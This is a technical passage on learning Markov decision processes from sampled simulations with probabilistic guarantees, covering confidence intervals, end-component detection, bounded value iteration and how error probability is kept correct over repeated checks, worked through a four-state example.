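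Let T̂(t) be the lower estimate for successor t, and let L(t) and U(t) be the current lower and upper bounds on the value of t, meaning the highest probability of reaching the target from there. The bounds for a state-action pair are

lower bound = Σ T̂(t) · L(t)

upper bound = Σ T̂(t) · U(t) + (1 − Σ T̂(t)).

For the lower bound, the algorithm assumes that all the leftover probability leads to states from which the target is unreachable. For the upper bound, it assumes that all of it leads to the target. Both bounds hold if the lower estimates are correct, because every successor has a value between 0 and 1. If the algorithm has already identified the pit as a dead end, the bounds for "go" are 0.886 and 1 after 1,000 tries, and 0.928 and 0.968 after 10,000.

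Using the plain frequency instead would give 0.948 as both the lower and the upper bound, but the upper bound would be wrong because the true probability is 0.95. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) describes a more serious version of the same mistake. In a sepsis treatment model learned from data, a change of dosage may seem sufficient to prevent a bad outcome, even though the outcome would still have occurred under another model that also fits the data.

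With the pit as the target, the leftover probability counts as falling in, so the upper bound for "go" is 0.072. The true probability is 0.05.

Both formulas use only lower estimates, so the one-sided margin with ln(1/δ_T) is enough to make the bounds correct. Ashok and colleagues need the two-sided form,

c = √(ln(2/δ_T) / (2n)),

for a different purpose, which is to prove that the bounds eventually get as close together as the user wants. That proof also has to rule out lower estimates that are much too low. They leave open whether the one-sided version always converges. The two-sided form is also necessary if a method sets both limits of an interval directly, as k/n − c and k/n + c, and allows a total error of δ_T for the two. In practice the choice makes little difference. After 10,000 tries of "go", the two-sided margin is 0.0206 and the one-sided margin is 0.0197.

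### Tighter intervals from the same counts

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any quantity with a limited range, and its margin depends only on the number of tries. But an event that happens 95% of the time varies much less from sample to sample than one that happens half the time. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) looks for methods that use this difference while keeping the guarantee.

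The most reliable of these is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Its lower limit is the value of p for which k or more successes in n tries would have probability δ_T/2. Its upper limit is the value for which k or fewer successes would have that probability. The limits have no simple formula, but standard statistical software computes them. For 9,480 successes in 10,000 tries and δ_T = 0.00042, the interval is 0.9397 to 0.9555. The two-sided Hoeffding interval is 0.9274 to 0.9686, which is about 2.6 times as wide, and would need about 68,000 tries to be as narrow.

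The Clopper-Pearson bound is also tighter with fewer samples. After 1,000 tries with 52 falls, the lower limit on the probability of falling into the pit is about 0.03, so the upper bound for "go" is about 0.97, compared with 1 from Hoeffding's inequality.

Kueffner and colleagues prove that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the two-sided Hoeffding interval. If p equals Hoeffding's upper limit, the probability of k or fewer successes is at most δ_T/2 by Hoeffding's inequality. This probability falls as p rises, and it equals δ_T/2 at the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, so that limit cannot be higher than Hoeffding's. The argument for the lower limit is the same. The gain is smallest when the frequency is near one half, where, for high precision and this δ_T, Hoeffding's inequality needs only about 1.36 times as many samples as Clopper-Pearson.

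Meggendorfer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which is slightly narrower than Clopper-Pearson for frequencies near one half. Its error can exceed the limit for rare transitions, although they state that it stays below the limit for every p. For example, if a transition has probability 1 in 100,000 and the simulations try the action 1,000 times, the transition appears at least once in about 1% of cases. The Wilson lower bound with δ_T = 0.00042 is then at least 0.0000186, which is above the true probability, so the interval is wrong about 24 times as often as δ_T allows. The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't have this problem, so it is the better choice for a guarantee.

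Another approach estimates all the successors of a pair together. An L1 region contains every distribution whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

√(2 · (ln(2^m − 2) + ln(1/δ′)) / n),

where m is the number of successors and δ′ is the error allowed for the whole pair. This takes into account that the probabilities sum to 1. But with two successors it gives exactly the two-sided Hoeffding interval, and with more successors the region grows quickly. With 16 successors and δ′ = 0.05/6, an L1 region of a given size takes about three times as many samples as with two. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore prefer to estimate each transition separately.

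### Transitions that need no estimate

Some transition probabilities follow from the structure of the MDP or do not affect the answer. An algorithm that identifies them can divide all of the allowed error probability δ among the others.

"Detour" always leads to s1, so that transition has probability 1, but a black-box algorithm has to establish this from samples. After 10,000 tries, the one-sided Hoeffding estimate for s1 is 0.98. The gap compounds over longer routes, and twenty such steps in a row would reduce a lower bound of 1 to about 0.67, even though every step is certain to succeed.

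If a state-action pair has exactly two successors, one estimate is enough, because the two probabilities sum to 1. If "go" reaches the goal with probability between 0.9397 and 0.9555, it leads to the pit with probability between 0.0445 and 0.0603, so the two intervals are either both correct or both wrong. This works less well with three successors, because if two of the probabilities are known to within c, subtraction gives the third only to within 2c.

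The graph of possible transitions also shows which states, such as the pit and the goal, have value 0 or 1 whatever the exact probabilities are. Actions in these states need no estimates. Neither do actions inside an end component, which is a set of states and actions that the process can stay within forever under some policy. From any state of an end component, some policy reaches any other with probability 1, so all its states have the same value. In the example, s0 and s1 form an end component with "detour" and "back". Even if these two actions had several possible outcomes within the component, the probabilities of those outcomes would not matter.

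That leaves only "direct" and "go", each with two successors. Two estimates can share the error probability of 0.05, so each gets 0.025, which is 60 times the earlier δ_T. The interval for "go" after 10,000 tries has now shrunk to a quarter of its original width:

| Method | Error allowed | Probability of the goal | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided Hoeffding | 0.00042 | 0.9274–0.9686 | 0.041 |
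| Clopper-Pearson | 0.00042 | 0.9397–0.9555 | 0.016 |
| Clopper-Pearson with known support | 0.025 | 0.9428–0.9529 | 0.010 |

In 2017, Bharadwaj, Le Roux and colleagues went further in *Reduction Techniques for Model Checking and Learning in MDPs*, using the graph to compare actions. If every route from action a to the goal passes through a state t, taking a cannot be better than already being in t. So if some policy reaches t with certainty without using a, the algorithm can remove a without estimating its probabilities. In tests on two standard case studies, this made the MDPs much smaller than earlier reductions had, and in a grid world it greatly shortened the learning time. The reduction does not help in the four-state example, where "direct" and "go" can each lead to the goal or the pit, so finding the better action requires estimating their probabilities.

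Meggendorfer and colleagues also merge steps. If a state has only one transition leading into it, the algorithm can estimate the probability of passing through that state to each later outcome, instead of estimating the steps separately. Each merger saves one estimate. The same idea works for larger regions, where the algorithm estimates only how likely each exit is for each entrance and each choice of actions inside. But there can be more of these combinations than transitions they replace. If simulations rarely reach the exits, one may also need very many steps to produce a useful observation.

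Treating different state-action pairs as independent also raises the error probability allowed per pair, from 0.00833 to 0.00851 for six pairs and δ = 0.05. This assumes that the number of times each pair is tried does not depend on outcomes elsewhere, which is often false when the algorithm chooses actions as it goes. The union bound does not need this assumption, so it is the safer choice given how small the gain is.

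### Which savings need a known support

Clopper-Pearson intervals and the small gain from independence don't require knowing the support, but all the other improvements do. If "back" had an unseen transition to the pit, s0 and s1 would not form an end component with "detour" and "back", so ignoring the probabilities of "back" could make the answer wrong.

If the algorithm knows only the number of successors, as in the grey-box setting of Ashok and colleagues, it can apply the same savings to a pair once it has seen all of that pair's successors. It can also tighten the bounds by giving the leftover probability the lowest or highest value among the actual successors, instead of 0 or 1. For "detour" this removes the loss of 0.02, because all the probability has to go to s1. In the 2019 experiments, the algorithm brought the interval's width below 0.1 on 14 of 16 benchmarks within six minutes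 when it knew the number of successors, but on only six within half an hour when it didn't. Part of the difference arose because knowing the number made loops easier to detect.

In a black box, the algorithm first has to learn the support from samples. To do this, Kueffner and colleagues add up the lower estimates of all the successors seen so far. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the leftover probability is below p_min, which is too little for another successor. For "go", the Hoeffding estimates add up to 0.96 after 10,000 tries. This is above 0.95, so the goal and the pit are the only successors. After 1,000 tries the sum is only 0.886. (A more direct test for unseen exits needs far fewer tries.)

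Meggendorfer and colleagues give the threshold as p_min instead of 1 − p_min, which must be a slip. With a threshold of 0.05, ten visits to the goal in a row would be enough to conclude that "go" never leads to the pit, even though such a run happens 60% of the time.

### How many samples the improvements save

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured the savings on nine models, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. Their baseline divided δ equally among all transitions and used Hoeffding's inequality. They first calculated how many samples each method needs in the worst case to estimate every transition probability to a given precision, with δ = 0.1:

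| Improvement | Average reduction factor | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| One or two successors | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Independence | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| End components | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Merging steps | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All of these, with Wilson intervals | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| Also skipping what a given target makes irrelevant | 91 | 1,579 |

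The average of 91 is misleading because one version of a model based on Pac-Man accounts for most of it. The median over the 26 model versions is about 5. The safer Clopper-Pearson interval saves almost as much as the Wilson interval, so there is little reason to accept the Wilson interval's errors on rare transitions.

These calculations assume a frequency of one half, where better intervals help least. For a more realistic test, Meggendorfer and colleagues simulated each model with randomly chosen actions and computed the baseline's interval for the reachability value. They then looked for the smallest part of the same data that gave their improved method an interval at least as narrow. The improved method needed less data by a factor of 2 to 134, and by more than a factor of 10 on six of the nine models. The largest reduction was on a model of a protocol for assigning network addresses,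 where 455 runs were enough instead of 61,140.

The width of the resulting intervals matters as much as the reduction in runs. In the best case the width was 0.042, which is narrow enough to be useful. For a model of a wireless network, the improved method cut the number of runs fourteenfold, from about 2.5 million to 179,046, but the interval it had to match was 0.91 wide, which leaves the reachability value almost unknown.

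## Detecting loops and computing bounds on the value

A simulation can stop when it reaches the goal. A simulation that falls into the pit, or keeps moving between s0 and s1, never reaches the goal and never ends by itself, so an algorithm needs a rule for concluding that a simulation is stuck. The upper bound on the reachability value depends on the same rule, because it can fall below 1 only if the algorithm has established that some simulations will never reach the goal.

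### End components

A run can get stuck only in an end component. An end component is a set of states together with a set of actions that cannot lead out of those states and are enough to get from any of them to any other. It is maximal if no larger end component contains it. The four-state example has three maximal end components: the goal, the pit, and the states s0 and s1 with the actions "detour" and "back". The actions "direct" and "go" lead out of s0 and s1, but a policy can avoid them.

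Brázdil and colleagues recall that, under any policy, a run eventually stays inside one maximal end component forever with probability 1. A run that never reaches the goal therefore ends up, with probability 1, in an end component that does not contain the goal. Standard graph algorithms find all maximal end components quickly if the possible transitions are known. An algorithm that has only samples can find only candidates, which are sets of states that look closed in the partial model. A candidate may have an exit that no simulation has taken yet.

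### Testing for a missed exit

If a state-action pair in a candidate does have an exit, n samples of the pair miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n, as with any other successor. Requiring this to be at most δ_T, the error probability allowed for one transition, gives

n ≥ ln(δ_T) / ln(1 − p_min).

In the example, δ_T is 0.00042 and p_min is 0.05, so n must be at least 7.78/0.0513 ≈ 151.7, which rounds up to 152 samples. The required number of samples grows roughly in proportion to 1/p_min. With p_min = 0.0001, it would be about 140,000.

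The test comes from Daca and colleagues' work on Markov chains, where states offer no choice of action, so a candidate must have no exits at all. In an MDP, a candidate only needs some actions that stay inside, so Ashok and colleagues apply the test only to the staying pairs. To accept the loop between s0 and s1, their algorithm needs 152 samples of "detour" and 152 of "back", however often "direct" and "go" have left the loop. It also keeps its counts between simulations, so the first simulation to reach the pit has to stay there for 152 steps, but later ones can stop after one.

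Stopping a simulation too early only means collecting fewer samples, as long as every reachable state keeps some chance of being reached, whereas lowering an upper bound because of a false end component can make the final answer wrong. A program can therefore use a rule that takes less work for stopping than for computing bounds. The program of Palasamudram and colleagues ends a run that has found no new state for |S|² steps, where |S| is the number of states. Before it treats a candidate as an end component, it checks whether it has enough samples and collects more if not.

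Missed exits need their own share of the total error probability δ. Ashok and colleagues argue that they don't, because a missed exit would contradict the lower estimates of the transition probabilities, whose errors δ already covers. But their inequality fails for the numbers used here. If 152 samples of "detour" all lead to s1, the lower estimate for that transition is only 0.84. An exit with probability 0.05 would leave a true probability of 0.95, so the estimate would be correct and the exit would still be missing. Palasamudram and colleagues set aside a separate share for this error. The cost is small. If half of δ = 0.05 goes to missed exits, the test needs 166 samples instead of 152, and the margin for "go" after 10,000 tries grows from 0.0197 to 0.0206. (The calculations of the bounds below keep the old margin, so that they match the earlier figures.)

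Overestimating p_min is more serious. Suppose the pit is not quite absorbing, and each step there leads to the goal with probability 0.001. Every fall into the pit eventually leads to the goal, so the reachability value is 1. If the algorithm still assumes that p_min is 0.05, it accepts the pit as a dead end after 152 samples without an exit, which happens with probability 0.999^152 ≈ 0.86. Later falls add only one sample each. After 520 falls, the exit is still unseen with probability about 0.51, in which case the upper bound for "go" is 0.968, although the true value is 1. When the target is a failure state, the same mistake makes a system look safer than it is.

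### Updating the bounds

Bounded value iteration combines the estimates for single transitions into bounds on the reachability value. Every target state starts with a lower bound of 1 and every other state with 0. All upper bounds start at 1. For every non-target state s and action a, each round then computes the bounds L(s, a) and U(s, a) with the formulas given for the partial model, and takes the maximum over the actions in each state:

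L(s) = max L(s, a)

U(s) = max U(s, a).

Both lines use a maximum because the value is the best any policy can achieve. A policy can choose the action with the highest lower bound, and no action can do better than the highest upper bound.

Once the exit test has set the pit's upper bound to 0, the bounds for "go" after 10,000 tries are 0.928 and 0.968, as before. Suppose the simulations have also tried the other three actions 10,000 times each, and "direct" has reached the goal 9,000 times. Its bounds are then 0.880 and 0.920. "Detour" has always led to s1 and "back" always to s0, so each of these transitions has a lower estimate of 0.980. The bounds for s0 and s1 develop as follows:

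| | L(s0) | L(s1) | U(s0) | U(s1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 0.880 | 0.928 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 1 | 1 |
| After any later round | 0.910 | 0.928 | 1 | 1 |

The lower bounds reach their final values after two rounds, but the upper bounds never change. The upper bound for s0 stays at 1 because "detour" leads to s1, whose upper bound is 1, and the upper bound for s1 stays at 1 because "back" leads to s0.

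More samples would not help. Even with the exact probabilities, the equations for the two values are

V(s0) = max(0.90, V(s1))

V(s1) = max(0.95, V(s0)),

and any common value between 0.95 and 1 satisfies both. The true values are the smallest solution. Iteration from above stops at the largest one, which would be correct only if going round the loop forever counted as success.

### Lowering the bounds or merging the loop

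A run that stays in the loop forever never reaches the goal, so the value of the loop's states is at most that of its best exit. The exits are "direct", with an upper bound of 0.920, and "go", with 0.968. Ashok and colleagues therefore lower, or "deflate", the upper bounds of both s0 and s1 to 0.968. If an end component contains a target state, its upper bound stays at 1. If it has no target state and no exit, like the pit, its upper bound becomes 0.

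In a black box, the algorithm has to deflate again after every round. The estimate for "back" leaves a probability of 0.02 unaccounted for, and the algorithm computes the upper bound as if all of it led to the goal. One round after deflating, the upper bound for s1 is therefore 0.98 · 0.968 + 0.02, slightly more than 0.968, and without further deflating it would climb back to 1.

Palasamudram and colleagues instead collapse each maximal end component into a single state. The merged state keeps "direct" and "go" with their estimated probabilities, while "detour" and "back" become actions that lead from the merged state to itself. These staying actions get the value 0, or 1 if the component contains a target. The algorithm then resets all bounds and starts the iteration again. This gives a better lower bound than deflating does:

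| | Lower bound for s0 | Upper bound for s0 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.910 | 1 |
| Deflating | 0.910 | 0.968 |
| Collapsing | 0.928 | 0.968 |

Deflating changes only the upper bounds, so the lower bound for s0 still includes a 2% loss for the uncertainty about "detour". Collapsing removes this loss because, once the exit test has accepted the loop, a policy can get from s0 to s1 with probability 1. However, deflating also works for two-player games, where states in the same end component can have different values because one player may be able to prevent the other from moving between them. Merging the states would then be wrong.

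### When to stop iterating

With known probabilities, the lower bounds alone converge to the true values, and until about a decade ago popular model checkers computed only these bounds. Brázdil and colleagues point out that these tools had no sound rule for stopping, so they could stop far from the true value. The leaky MDP from the discussion of assumptions, where "wait" leads to the goal with probability 0.000001, is an extreme case. A tool that stops when no value has changed by more than 0.000001 would stop after one round and report 0.000001, although the true value is 1. One can calculate in advance a number of rounds that is always enough, but this number grows exponentially with the size of the model and is far too large for most models.

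With an upper bound, it is sound to stop when the two bounds for the start state are less than ε apart. In the leaky MDP, the upper bound is still 1 after the first round, so the gap is almost 1 and the iteration continues. Two groups found this stopping rule independently, and both identified end components as the only obstacle to the bounds meeting.

With estimated probabilities, the bounds may never get within ε of each other. In the example, the collapsed model gives 0.928 and 0.968 however many rounds follow, and only more samples can bring the two closer. Ashok and colleagues therefore run a limited number of rounds after each batch of simulations. The limit grows from batch to batch, so that later computations have time to converge. Cutting the iteration short does no harm to correctness. If the transition estimates and the end components are correct, the true value lies between the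 bounds after every round, and an early stop only leaves a wider interval. (Repeating the whole computation after each batch does require a further division of δ.)

### Using the bounds to guide simulations

The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues chooses actions at random in the first batch of simulations. In later batches, it picks the action with the highest upper bound in each state and breaks ties at random. Brázdil and colleagues explain that this optimism helps narrow the interval between the bounds, because more samples will raise the action's lower bound if it is as good as its upper bound suggests and reduce its upper bound if it isn't.

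The rule also saves samples by avoiding actions that can no longer be optimal. In the example, "direct" has an upper bound of 0.920, which is below the lower bound of 0.928 for "go". Trying "direct" again would tighten its own bounds but not the bounds on the reachability value. In larger models, the algorithm can skip whole regions for this reason. On a benchmark with 27,766 states, Ashok and colleagues found the exact value in the grey-box setting after exploring 7% of the states.

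Ashok and colleagues expect that, after deflating, staying in a loop and taking its best exit will have the same upper bound, so that simulations sometimes take the exit. This is true in a grey box, but in a black box the leftover probability makes the upper bound for staying slightly higher. In s1, the upper bound is 0.9677 for "go" and 0.98 · 0.9677 + 0.02 ≈ 0.9683 for "back". A simulation that always follows the highest upper bound therefore goes back to s0, takes "detour" for the same reason, and circles until the exit test ends it. It never tries "go" again, so the interval stops shrinking. Kueffner and colleagues collapse end components before they start simulating, which leaves only the exits to choose from.

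Random exploration is another remedy. At each step, the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues uses the bounds to choose an action with probability 1 − μ and picks any available action at random with probability μ, which can be any positive number up to 1. They need this mainly because their algorithm has to guess p_min, so its early bounds may be wrong. While the bounds are correct, the best action's upper bound can't fall below its true value, so the action can still be chosen. If the bounds are wrong, its upper bound can fall below that of an inferior action. Without random choices, the simulations would then never try the best action again, and the error would remain.

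With μ = 0.1, a simulation picks each of two available actions with probability at least 0.05. Even if the bounds favoured "direct" in s0 and "back" in s1, at least 1 in 400 simulations, or about 250 in every 100,000, would take "detour" followed by "go". However, this wastes some simulations on actions that the algorithm has already ruled out. Reaching the end of a long chain of states by random choices alone can also be extremely unlikely.

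### Reading off a policy

The bounds describe what some policy can achieve, but a user often wants the policy itself. Taking the action with the highest upper bound in every state is not enough. In the example, this would select "detour" in s0 and "back" in s1, so the policy would loop forever and reach the goal with probability 0, although both states have an upper bound of 0.968.

Palasamudram and colleagues avoid this by treating each end component as a whole. They first find its best exit, which here is "go" in s1. The policy takes that exit in s1 and heads for s1 from every other state in the component. Finding the way to s1 is a smaller reachability problem, with s1 as the target and only the staying actions available. In s0, the solution is "detour". Choosing at random among the staying actions would also work, because a random walk in a finite end component eventually visits every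 state with probability 1, though it may take longer.

They select the best exit, and the best action in states outside end components, by the upper bound. That is safe if the simulations have tried every action often enough, which their proof requires. It is not safe if the algorithm stops as soon as the interval for the start state is narrow. Suppose the simulations have tried "go" 40,000 times and "direct" only 1,000 times, and the observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities. The bounds are then:

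| | Lower bound | Upper bound | True probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "go" | 0.940 | 0.960 | 0.95 |
| "direct" | 0.838 | 0.962 | 0.90 |

Once the loop is collapsed, the interval for the reachability value runs from 0.940 to 0.962, a width of 0.022. But the action "direct" has the higher upper bound because it was simulated less often, so a policy that follows the upper bound takes it and falls short of the optimum by 0.05, more than twice the width of the interval.

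Choosing actions by the lower bound avoids the problem. This selects "go", and if the estimates are correct, the policy that heads for s1 and takes "go" reaches the goal with probability at least 0.940. The upper bound is better for choosing actions during simulations, since it favors actions that might be good, but the lower bound is better for choosing a policy that somebody will use, because the data already support it.

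### Learning the support first

The algorithm described so far tests for missed exits only when it detects a possible loop. Kueffner and colleagues propose instead using part of δ, for example half, to learn the complete support, and then using the rest to proceed as in a grey box.

The exit test can establish the support. The four-state example has 120 potential transitions, so each gets an error probability of 0.025/120. If a transition exists, the probability that 166 samples of its state-action pair all miss it is at most 0.025/120. After 166 samples of each of the six pairs, or 996 in total, the probability that the algorithm has missed any transition is at most 0.025. The criterion of Kueffner and colleagues waits until the lower estimates of a pair's transition probabilities add up to 1 − p_min. With estimates from Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 1,700 samples of "detour" and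 6,800 of "go", because it also has to estimate how the probability is divided among the successors. For a pair with one successor, a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound reduces the number to 166, the same as for the exit test.

Once the algorithm knows the support, dead ends and end components need no further test, and only "direct" and "go" still require probability estimates. They share the remaining 0.025, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for "go" after 10,000 tries is 0.942 to 0.953:

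| Knowledge of the support | Method | Interval for "go" | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not learned separately | One-sided Hoeffding | 0.928–0.968 | 0.039 |
| Learned from samples | Clopper-Pearson | 0.942–0.953 | 0.011 |
| Known in advance | Clopper-Pearson | 0.943–0.953 | 0.010 |

Having to learn the support, instead of knowing it, costs only about 0.001 in width.

Sampling takes more runs when simulations rarely reach some states. If a run enters a state with probability 1 in 10,000 and leaves it at once, collecting 166 samples of a single action there takes about 1.7 million runs. An algorithm that tests only suspected loops can skip such a state and leave the state's bounds at 0 and 1. This widens the interval for the start state by at most 0.0001 if no policy makes the visit more likely. The two-step method can also skip such states if it treats any state-action pair with too few samples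 as if it might lead to any state.

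## Keeping the error rate correct over repeated checks

The error calculations so far are valid for a single look at the data. But nobody knows in advance how many simulations will make the interval narrow enough, so programs look repeatedly. Kueffner and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a cycle of three steps:

1. Sample: run a batch of simulations and add the outcomes to the transition counts.
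2. Infer: turn the counts into confidence intervals, which gives an interval MDP.
3. Solve: compute lower and upper bounds on the reachability value.

If the bounds are less than ε apart, the program stops and reports them. Otherwise it collects more data. The program should not use the full error probability δ in every round, even though only the last interval counts, because the data determine which interval is last.

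### Checking a coin after every batch

Suppose we toss a fair coin in batches of equal size and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability of heads after each batch, using all the tosses so far. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value of 0.5, but the chance that at least one of them misses it is higher. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives figures for the equivalent problem in medicine, where researchers test repeatedly whether two equally good treatments differ:

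| Number of looks | Probability of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |

The figures are for normally distributed measurements, but large batches of coin tosses behave almost the same way. Someone who declares a coin biased as soon as an interval excludes 0.5 will do so for a fair coin 19% of the time within ten batches.

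A model checker stops for a different reason, namely that the interval has become narrow. This can also bias the result, because the width often depends on the outcomes. Suppose a tester wants to bound the probability that "go" leads to the pit in the four-state example. The tester uses the interval from 0 to a 95% upper bound (the one-sided version of Clopper-Pearson) and stops as soon as it is narrower than 0.05. The true probability is exactly 0.05, so any interval narrow enough to stop is wrong. The fewer falls the tester happens to see, the sooner this happens:

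| Falls so far | Tries after which the tester stops | Probability of having stopped by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 93 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 124 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 153 | 0.106 |

After 153 tries, the probability of a wrong answer is already twice the permitted 5%, even though each 95% bound is valid on its own.

### What the law of the iterated logarithm proves

If the tester never gives up, the probability of a wrong answer rises to 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far an average strays from its limit. After n tosses of a fair coin, the frequency of heads typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.5/√n. With probability 1, however, there are infinitely many n at which it differs by nearly

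√(ln ln n / (2n)).

Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the observed frequency, and their width is at most a constant times √(ln(1/δ)/n). The frequency, however, repeatedly deviates from the true probability of 0.5 by an amount proportional to √(ln ln n/n). Because ln ln n grows without limit, if δ stays the same in every round, the intervals eventually become too narrow and one of them excludes 0.5. Kueffner and colleagues conclude that, for a small enough δ, the probability that all the intervals are correct is 0 instead of 1 − δ.

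This proves that the procedure is certain to fail if it stops as soon as the interval excludes the true probability. No real program can follow that rule, because the true probability is unknown. An ordinary program stops when the interval is narrower than ε, and we cannot tell from the theorem alone how often that rule fails. In some cases reusing δ is harmless. For example, the width of a Hoeffding interval for a single coin depends only on the number of tosses, so we can calculate before the first toss when the procedure will stop, and the usual guarantee applies.

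Kueffner and colleagues also construct an MDP in which the ordinary rule fails with probability 1. The goal is two steps away. The first step succeeds with probability p and the second always succeeds, but the simulations include the second step too rarely to provide any information about it. The interval for the value therefore runs from 0 to the upper bound on p. If ε equals p, the interval becomes narrow enough to stop only when that bound is too low, as in the tester's case. This failure requires an unlucky choice of ε and an unusual way of sampling. With a larger ε, the procedure would usually stop earlier and give a correct interval.

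The evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. Kueffner and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Frey in which reused Clopper-Pearson intervals exceed the permitted error for some parameters. But they found no case in which existing programs that use Hoeffding's inequality reliably fail. This is because the inequality gives wider intervals than necessary. For a fair coin, a 95% Hoeffding interval misses the true value only about 0.7% of the time, and by Pocock's calculation, twenty checks with a 0.75% error rate each give a total error of 5%. The law of the iterated logarithm guarantees swings that eventually exceed the Hoeffding interval, but only after about 10¹⁷ tosses.

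### Published methods that reuse δ

In their appendix, Kueffner and colleagues list six works whose correctness proofs fail because they reuse δ in every round:

- Weininger and colleagues (2021), on games that model the tracking of information flow
- Agarwal and colleagues (2022), on long-run average rewards
- Suilen and colleagues (2022), on learning MDPs with guarantees at any time
- Baier and colleagues (2023), on finding policies with limited access to samples
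- Badings and colleagues (2023), on controlling continuous systems with irregular noise
- Perez and colleagues, on goals in temporal logic

According to Kueffner and colleagues, such proofs show that each interval is correct with probability 1 − δ and take for granted that the same holds for the interval at which the procedure stops. A failed proof does not mean that the published results are wrong, but it does leave them without the PAC guarantee. (Meggendorfer and colleagues had already objected to the method of Suilen and colleagues for another reason, which is that its way of updating intervals rules out a PAC guarantee.)

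Chen and Chen (2013), in *Exact Group Sequential Methods for Estimating a Binomial Proportion*, criticise an earlier method by Franzén for the same mistake. They say it assumes that an interval designed for a fixed sample size keeps its confidence level when sampling stops because the interval is narrow enough.

### Giving each round its own share of δ

Of the methods of this type that Kueffner and colleagues survey, only the 2019 algorithm of Ashok and colleagues divides δ among the rounds. Round i gets an error probability of δ/2^i. The shares δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on add up to δ, so by the union bound the probability that any round goes wrong is at most δ, however many rounds there are. (Methods that guess p_min in stages use shares that add up in the same way.)

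With δ = 0.05, the tenth round gets 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In the four-state example, the algorithm divides this among 120 possible transitions. If the program has tried "go" 10,000 times by then, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is

√(ln(120 · 1,024 / 0.05) / (2 · 10,000)) ≈ 0.0271,

compared with 0.0197 for a single look at the same data. The margin is 37% wider, and making up for this would take 89% more tries. For a single coin, where δ does not have to cover other transitions, the tenth interval is 70% wider.

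Later rounds are worse, because the shares shrink so fast. Shares proportional to 1/i² also add up to δ if round i gets 6δ/(π²i²), and they shrink more slowly. The table shows how many times wider the margin for "go" is than with a single look at the same data:

| Round | Share δ/2^i | Share 6δ/(π²i²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 3.15 | 1.50 |

*Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) similarly notes that shares which shrink this fast lead to intervals with essentially 100% confidence at large sample sizes, far more than the user asked for.

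If every round adds the same number of tries, halving the shares keeps the interval from shrinking to zero. The logarithm in the margin and the number of tries both grow in proportion to i, so the margin levels off. With 10,000 new tries of "go" per round, it never falls below √(ln 2 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0059. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this happens with all the standard intervals. Ashok and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in every round of their experiments, although their convergence proof allows the number to vary. Doubling the batch size each round solves the problem, but a program that narrowly misses the target ε then has to finish a batch about as large as all the earlier ones together.

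The union bound is also wasteful because it ignores the overlap between rounds. The tenth round reuses all the data from the ninth, so both are often wrong together, but the bound adds up their error probabilities as if this could not happen. For ten rounds and a total error of 5%, the union bound with equal shares allows 0.5% per round, while Pocock's calculation, which accounts for the overlap, allows 1.06%. However, his method requires the number of rounds to be fixed in advance.

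### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence can exploit the overlap without fixing the number of looks. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of tries t, such that

Pr(for every t, the interval after t tries contains p) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ordinary confidence intervals satisfy only a weaker condition, that for each t, the interval after t tries contains p with probability at least 1 − δ. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the stronger condition puts "for every t" inside the probability, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain p. An analyst can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, without raising the error rate. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, and Kueffner and colleagues adapt several constructions of such intervals to MDPs.

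The simplest construction calculates ordinary intervals only at certain numbers of tries, chosen in advance as a grid. Each interval gets a share of δ and is kept until the next grid point. This is the same idea as dividing δ among rounds, applied to the tries of a single action. A denser grid leaves a smaller share of δ for each interval, but with a sparser grid new data go unused for longer.

Stitching fills the gaps. It divides the tries into blocks that grow geometrically, gives each block a share of δ, and uses a bound that holds at every try within the block at once. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive a simple formula in this way. Rescaled to outcomes of 0 and 1, the margin after t tries is

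0.85 · √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ)) / t).

For one transition with δ = 0.05, the two-sided margins after 10,000 tries are:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one look planned for exactly 10,000 tries | 0.014 |
| Hoeffding after every try, shares proportional to 1/i² | 0.034 |
| Hoeffding after 2, 4, 8, ... tries, shares proportional to 1/i² | 0.024 |
| Stitching | 0.021 |

Stitching lets the test stop at any time, but its interval is about 55% wider than the interval for a single planned check. Unlike the δ/2^i schedule, stitching keeps this percentage nearly constant as the data grow.

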